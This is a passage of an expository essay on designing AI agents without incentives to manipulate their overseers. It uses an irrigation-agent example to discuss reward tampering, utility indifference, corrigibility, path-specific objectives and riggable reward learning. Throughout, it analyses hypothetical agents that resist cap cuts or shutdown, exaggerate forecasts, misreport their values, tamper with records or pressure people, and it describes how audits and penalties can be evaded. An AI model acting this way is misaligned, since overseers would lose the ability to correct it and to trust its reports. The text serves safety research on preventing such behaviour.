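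The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, so the district couldn't conclude that random assignment would be enough without the repeat checks. The plants also had reason to fear enforcement, and a more accurate record might have achieved little if the state had ignored it.

On the farm, this means that the district, rather than the farm's owner, should choose and pay whoever calibrates the meter, and should sometimes send a second person to measure again. If the second measurement always exposes a false reading and the district repeats one check in five, the sanction has to exceed five times the gain. For a false reading that gives the irrigation agent ten extra units for one week, the sanction has to exceed 2,750.

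The auditor of an AI agent may be a program that classifies the agent's actions. An operator that can choose between classifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one, which weakens the audit without any tampering. Assigning classifiers at random should help, but less so if they all use the same underlying model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Refused work, wrong prices and a new target

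An outside gate also stops useful actions. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the burst but only 14% of those during it. Many of the refused purchases may have been sensible, since prices were about to rise. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine purchases had to wait for the next period.

Exceptions recovered most of this lost work. An authority that could approve up to 50 exceptions per period brought purchases after the burst back to 93% of their normal level, but added $75,000 of exposure. The accounts record this as approved risk, but the company can still lose the money. If the authority approves nearly everything, as most of Ramp's approvers would have done after a favourable comment from a colleague, the exceptions effectively raise the cap. That's why Mohammadi limits how many the authority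 can grant.

A shared account also lets one agent use up what the others need. When one workflow misbehaved, another on the same account completed only 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. But an attacker that can't steal money may still be able to stop a company's work by filling the account with reservations. If the district's farms competed to sell lettuce, an agent could likewise reserve water it didn't intend to draw, to keep other farms from using it. The district could let unused reservations expire quickly or charge a small fee for them.

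Charges that are too high do visible damage. When Mohammadi multiplied the correct charges by four, agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases by value, which a manager would notice at once. Charges that are too low go unnoticed until the losses occur, so Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side. But people will complain only about the high charges, so an authority that corrects its prices in response to complaints will gradually make them too low.

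Another weakness of using a quantile is that it ignores how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the agent can send water through an old pipe that has a 3% chance of bursting and wasting 500 units. The expected waste is 15 units, but the 95% quantile is zero, so the agent is charged nothing for the risk. Over twenty uses, the chance of at least one burst is about 46%. An agent that looks for actions with low charges would therefore tend to choose those with rare but severe consequences. Mohammadi mentions an alternative, expected shortfall, which averages the loss over the worst 5% of cases. It would charge the agent 300 units for each use of the pipe, and the agent would probably use another one.

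When a separate service enforces the impact limit, an agent has to influence that service to get more room. The service includes the list of action classes, the tool specifications, the pricing model, the record of which agent belongs to which account, and the people who approve exceptions. An error in any of these can benefit every agent in the fleet at once. Mohammadi says the shared budget itself becomes the target. Chen's gate does not protect against stolen credentials, hidden channels, or an attacker who can issue tokens directly.

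One well-guarded service is probably still easier to defend than a separate limit inside every agent, and its records make manipulation easier to detect. In the second section's inequality, G > C + pS, an outside account raises the cost of manipulation, C, and the probability of detection, p. It doesn't reduce the gain, G, because an extra unit of water is worth the same to the irrigation agent no matter who keeps the account.

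## Objectives that remove the reason to manipulate

A designer who can choose the irrigation agent's objective can try to pick one that gives the agent nothing to gain from manipulation, so that it has no reason to exaggerate even when nobody is checking.

### Judging every week by today's cap

Jürgen Schmidhuber met a version of this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function that scored them. His solution was to have the agent use its current reward function to score the futures it predicts. The agent then gains nothing by planning to rewrite its reward function, because the current one scores that plan. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when this works.

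An irrigation agent that judges every future week by today's cap, baseline and charge rates has no reason to exaggerate its forecast (see the second section). But it may have a new reason to interfere if it foresees that its later decisions will follow whatever rule is in force then.

Suppose the district is considering cutting the cap to 60. An agent that foresees the effect expects to draw only 60 units next week, worth 7,800 instead of 11,000, so it would give up as much as 3,200 a week to prevent the cut. It would also resist a justified increase to 110, because it would then draw more than today's rule allows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only possible reason to influence the rule is to preserve it. The design stops the agent from loosening its limit but also makes it oppose corrections.

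The alternative agent plans as if it will always follow today's rule. It expects to draw 100 units next week whatever the district decides, so it has no reason to influence the decision. When the new week begins, it reads the new cap and plans again.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. An agent is meant to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that evaluates plans with its current function and foresees changes to that function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes walks past the user and then gathers diamonds, as intended.

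Ignoring changes makes an agent plan badly. If the district announces in March that the cap will fall to 60 in June, the agent will still sow a crop that needs 100 units until August. Whether an agent ignores changes may depend on how it is trained. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common training method, may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may produce agents that take them into account.

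The argument also assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own choices. If a bank lends more to farms with larger caps, the agent can gain from an increase without drawing the extra water. The outside controller in the previous section breaks this assumption too. After a cut to 60, the controller would keep valves closed that the agent had planned to use. An agent that can predict this has a reason to prevent the cut, even if it scores every plan by today's rule. To remove that reason, the designer must keep future changes to the controller out of the agent's predictions as well as its score.

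Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designs agents along these lines. The agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes that action in the real world. In one design, people can enter new reward functions at a terminal, but in the agent's model later entries don't affect its rewards. Holtman imagines an agent that can either make ten paperclips or enter a reward function that gives an extremely high score. The agent enters the new function if it plans with an accurate model, but makes paperclips if it plans with the altered one.

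Holtman warns that indirect incentives can remain. An agent might consider threatening people into helping it, and its model of those people might predict that threats work better once nobody can reach the stop button. Similarly, an irrigation agent that planned to bully the neighbours into selling their water might want to keep the district from interfering, even though it was indifferent to the cap.

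### Compensating the agent for changes

A designer can adjust the agent's score so that changes don't matter to it, instead of hiding them from it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI wired to explosives that a person will detonate if it misbehaves. An AI that minds being destroyed will try to take control of the detonator. If it were indifferent to the explosion, leaving the detonator alone would be simpler.

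To create this indifference, Armstrong picks an event that may or may not happen and corrects the AI's utility in the cases where it does:

v = u − U₁ + U₀

Here u is the original utility, U₁ is the average utility the AI expects if the event happens, and U₀ is the average it expects if the event doesn't happen, given the same history up to that point. The correction makes the two averages equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the event's probability.

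For the farm, with V(B) again standing for the best harvest value under cap B, the correction is V(100) − V(B).

| Cap | Harvest value | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7,800 | +3,200 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 |
| 110 | 11,550 | −550 | 11,000 |
| 160 | 12,800 | −1,800 | 11,000 |

The corrections are points in the agent's objective, not money. They depend on the cap, not on how much water the agent draws, so the agent still irrigates as well as it can under whatever cap it has.

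A reward of the wrong size brings back the incentive to manipulate. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses it. The paper proves that the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely if the reward is too low, or more likely if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't press the button itself might do harm on purpose so that its programmers will press it.

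On the farm, suppose there is a 50% chance that the district will cut the cap to 60. A misleading report would cost the agent 100 and lower the chance to 30%. If the payment for a cut is P, the report changes the agent's expected score by

0.2 × (3,200 − P) − 100

so the agent gains from misleading the district if P is below 2,700. If a deliberate spill would cost the same and raise the chance of a cut to 70%, the agent gains from spilling if P is above 3,700. Any payment between these figures prevents both. But if each manipulation costs only 10, the payment has to be between 3,150 and 3,250.

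The right payment also changes with the weather. In the drought week from the second section, the agent loses 8,800 when its cap is cut from 100 to 60, so a payment of 3,200 leaves it with a strong reason to resist. In the wet week, it loses only 200, so the same payment gives it a net gain of 3,000 for getting its cap cut. The designer therefore needs to know the agent's true value function, V, for every situation it may face.

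Armstrong points out that people need access to the AI's utility function but don't have to understand it. The AI could calculate the corrections itself, probably better than a person could, but Armstrong calls delegating this potentially dangerous. If the district relies on the agent's reports instead, the agent can gain by misreporting. An agent that claims its first unit is worth 170 rather than 160 would receive 3,600 for the cut, 400 more than it loses.

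The timing of the calculation also matters. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the payment for shutting down equals what the AI would expect to earn once it has reached the button. This payment doesn't necessarily remove the AI's reason to avoid the button. Suppose the district decides on cuts after an inspection that stops the pumps for a day, and calculates the payment from what the farm could earn after the inspection. The payment then leaves out the lost day, so the agent has a reason to keep the inspectors away. A better payment would include everything the agent could have expected to earn without an inspection.

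A correction based on B also doesn't cover the other variables in the accounting rule. The agent would still earn 550 if ten units were added to the baseline or were missing from the record. The district could extend the correction to announced changes in the baseline or the charge rate, but it can't deduct anything for a false meter reading it doesn't know about.

Even with perfect compensation, an indifferent agent has no reason to report a mistake. Suppose a clerk enters a cap of 1,000 instead of 100. The agent draws 160 units, has 1,800 deducted and scores 11,000 as usual. If the clerk enters 10, the harvest is worth only 1,550, but compensation adds 9,450 and the score is again 11,000. In both cases, reporting the mistake to the district would take effort and gain the agent nothing. An indifferent agent also has no reason to make sure that a pump program it writes will obey later caps.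 Soares and colleagues require an agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, but they know of no design that meets all their requirements.

### Ignoring benefits that come through the cap

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive without calculating a payment. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want from it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a water district's judgement about the cap is arguably another. The agent's objective counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part:

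score(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

Here a is the action under consideration, Z is the delicate part of the world, and ā is a default action. U gives the value of a's other effects, with Z set to what it would have been if the agent had taken ā.

On the farm, Z is next week's cap, and the default action is to send a true forecast, which would leave the cap at 100. If the agent exaggerates and gets a cap of 110, the real two-week harvest rises from 22,000 to 22,550. But the formula scores the second week as if the cap were still 100, so the true and exaggerated forecasts both score 22,000.

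The agent can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because the formula values the short one as if the person were still there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, if the district raises the cap for its own reasons, the irrigation agent uses the extra water.

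The designer has to choose how to set Z. If the formula keeps the cap at today's value, the agent behaves like the one that ignores future changes and sows the thirsty crop in March. If the formula instead uses the cap predicted to follow from sensible default behaviour, it includes the June cut, and the agent can prepare for it. But somebody then has to estimate what the district would have decided if the agent had acted differently, which is another baseline that nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulator.

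One test of the idea used a simulated recommendation service, where small neural networks suggested topics to users. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and networks that made good predictions were more likely to be copied. With an ordinary objective, the users' preferences drifted, which made the users easier to predict. Treating the preferences as delicate slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and had little effect on accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

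Removing the incentive to manipulate the delicate part is enough only if that part is also stable, meaning that an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The farm's rolling baseline isn't stable, since it rises even under an agent that cares only about the current harvest. A path-specific objective wouldn't change that rise, though it would stop the agent from wasting water on a wet field just to raise the next baseline.

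Developers could use the same formula in training. In the second section's simulation, training favoured exaggerated letters because they earned more than honest ones. If developers score the second week with the cap that an honest letter would have brought, both kinds of letter earn the same and training no longer favours exaggeration. A language model might still exaggerate because of habits from its other training. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that the formula changes what simple learners do in a simulation, but they don't show that it would stop a general-purpose model from manipulating a real authority.

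Under this objective, the agent also gains nothing from an honest request, even in a dry summer when the farm needs 110 units. The district could ask for a forecast every month and give the agent a small reward for accuracy. A small reward might be enough because the agent no longer gains from a higher cap. In the second section's example, deterring a one-week exaggeration took a sanction above 5,500. The district would have to prevent the agent from earning the reward by spoiling the harvest to match a pessimistic forecast.

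### Learning the cap from evidence

An agent could also treat the right cap as a fact it has to find out. It would then gain nothing by forging the district's letter, just as repainting a bridge's weight limit doesn't make the bridge stronger. But whether this holds depends on how the agent learns.

Suppose the agent's instructions are to adopt the cap recommended by the first hydrologist it consults. There are two hydrologists, and each will recommend either 80 or 120.

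| What the agent expects | Average cap if it asks the first | Average cap if it asks the second | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first will say 120, the second 80 | 120 | 80 | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 100 | 100 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They will agree, with either figure equally likely | 100 | 100 | Uninfluenceable |

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) introduced these terms with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change what it should expect to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't affect. In the table's first row, the agent consults the first hydrologist because a cap of 120 is worth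 12,000 a week and a cap of 80 only 9,600, so it is choosing a cap rather than learning one. In the last row, both hydrologists report the same fact about the aquifer, which the agent can discover but not change.

A process can keep the right average and still produce the wrong result. Suppose the district tests the aquifer every week, with an equal chance of finding it full or low, and sets a cap of 120 if it is full and 80 if it is low. The agent can swap the two labels before the test. The average cap is still 100, so the process is unriggable. But the aquifer is low in droughts, when the farm needs more water. In a drought week, a cap of 120 is worth 28,800 and a cap of 80 is worth 20,800. In a wet week, the farm uses only 80 units under either cap. By swapping the labels, the agent therefore gains 8,000 in every drought week and loses nothing in wet weeks, while the district allows the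 most pumping when the aquifer is low.

Riggable learning also leads agents to ask needless questions and avoid unwelcome answers. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where banking earned 10 points and medicine 1, each step lost 0.1, and the mother's answer was the correct one. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the riggable agent walked to the mother to ask, although her answer was already certain. It earned 9.5 points, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight to the money and earned 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither and headed for the money, crediting itself with 4.9 points when its true score was −0.1. An irrigation agent with this fault might leave a letter unopened because it expected the letter to announce a cut.

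Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a hypothetical. They compare this to giving an agent its instructions in an envelope. An agent that has to follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it has to follow what the envelope *would* have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The irrigation agent would likewise follow the cap that the district would have set if the agent had never been switched on.

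But that cap may be badly wrong for a farm that does have an agent. Suppose the agent's pumping starts to dry out the trout stream, and the district cuts the cap to 60. Without the agent, the stream would have been healthy and the cap would still be 100, so the agent keeps using 100 as its cap. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. It seems severe for a safety limit, because the district will often want to change the cap in response to something the agent has done.

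The agent could instead treat the district's messages as evidence about the right cap. If it receives a cap of 1,000, it may suspect a typing error and ask, which an indifferent agent has no reason to do. This approach depends on the designer's assumptions about how messages relate to the right cap. If those assumptions lead the agent to conclude that a cut to 60 was a mistake, it will go on drawing 100. The agent might also go too far in seeking information, for example by drilling test wells all over the district or detaining a hydrologist.

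These problems suggest that the district should be able to change the learning process, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest an agent that both learns in an uninfluenceable way and ignores any future change to the learning process when planning. If the learning goes wrong, the district can replace it with a rule that returns whatever cap the district enters, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

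### Limiting what the agent can gain

A simpler approach is to make extra harvest above some level worthless to the agent. If the designer limits the agent's score to 11,000 a week, the agent gains nothing from a cap of 110 in an ordinary week. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task score, and this approach does the same for an agent with a cap.

The bound doesn't make the agent accept a lower cap, since a cap of 60 would still reduce its score by 3,200. The bound also fails in poor weeks. If x extra units are worth only 130x − x²/2, the agent scores 8,000 under a cap of 100 and 8,250 under a cap of 110, so it again has a reason to seek a higher cap. A bound low enough to work in every week would leave the agent with no reason to improve the harvest in good weeks.

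Holtman proposes a related safeguard, which stops an agent when its expected score rises above a threshold, to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power before people lose control of it. If the district set the threshold at 12,000 a week, the safeguard would stop the agent as soon as it found a way to remove its limit, before it took the first step, because its expected score would rise to 12,800. But a plan to gain ten units would raise the expected score only to 11,550 and wouldn't trigger the safeguard. An honest agent would trigger it in a drought week, when its 100 units are worth 25,000. The threshold therefore has to change with the weather, as the payment for a cut does.

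### Charging influence over the district as impact

The district could also count the agent's influence over the district's decisions as a kind of impact. Suppose it deducts one unit from the agent's allowance for every unit by which the agent's actions have raised the cap. If an exaggerated letter raises the cap from 100 to 110, the deduction of 10 leaves 100 units for water, so the agent gains nothing.

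The charge has to recur every week. If it applies only in the week the agent sends the letter, the agent draws 90 units that week and loses 650. It then gains 550 every week after that, so it is ahead two weeks later.

Using the account to guard against its own manipulation is circular, because the account treats influence like any other effect, with its own baseline, charge rate and record. An agent that can alter the record of its water use may also be able to alter the record of its influence. It could also persuade the district that its letter was only information and should carry no charge. That persuasion is itself influence, but the account will charge for it only if the district recognises it as such. If the agent hides the charge, the higher cap is again worth 550 a week.

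A separate record would remove the circularity. It could be a copy of every message between the agent and the district, held by someone who has no say over the cap. The agent might then try to influence the record-keeper, but storing complete copies takes less judgement than deciding how much harm a farm may do, so there would be less to influence. Somebody still has to decide which messages were manipulative. If the account counts all influence against the agent, it also cancels the benefit of an honest request.

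A general measure of harm probably won't penalize influence enough either. In the welfare sums that Clark discusses, the loss from capturing the people who can overrule an agent is proportional to their share of the population. If five board members run a district of 50,000 people, their share is one ten-thousandth. To deter the agent, the penalty would have to reflect the board's power over the limit rather than the number of board members.

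Soares and colleagues object to such penalties altogether. An agent that wants to mislead its programmers, and is penalized for deception, has a reason to look for ways to change their beliefs that don't meet the definition of deception. They consider code that runs such a search dangerous even when the programmers expect it to fail, and compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. On the farm, the agent would look for ways to raise the cap that the account doesn't classify as influence. For example, it could sow the crop that dies after one dry week and let the district draw its own conclusions.
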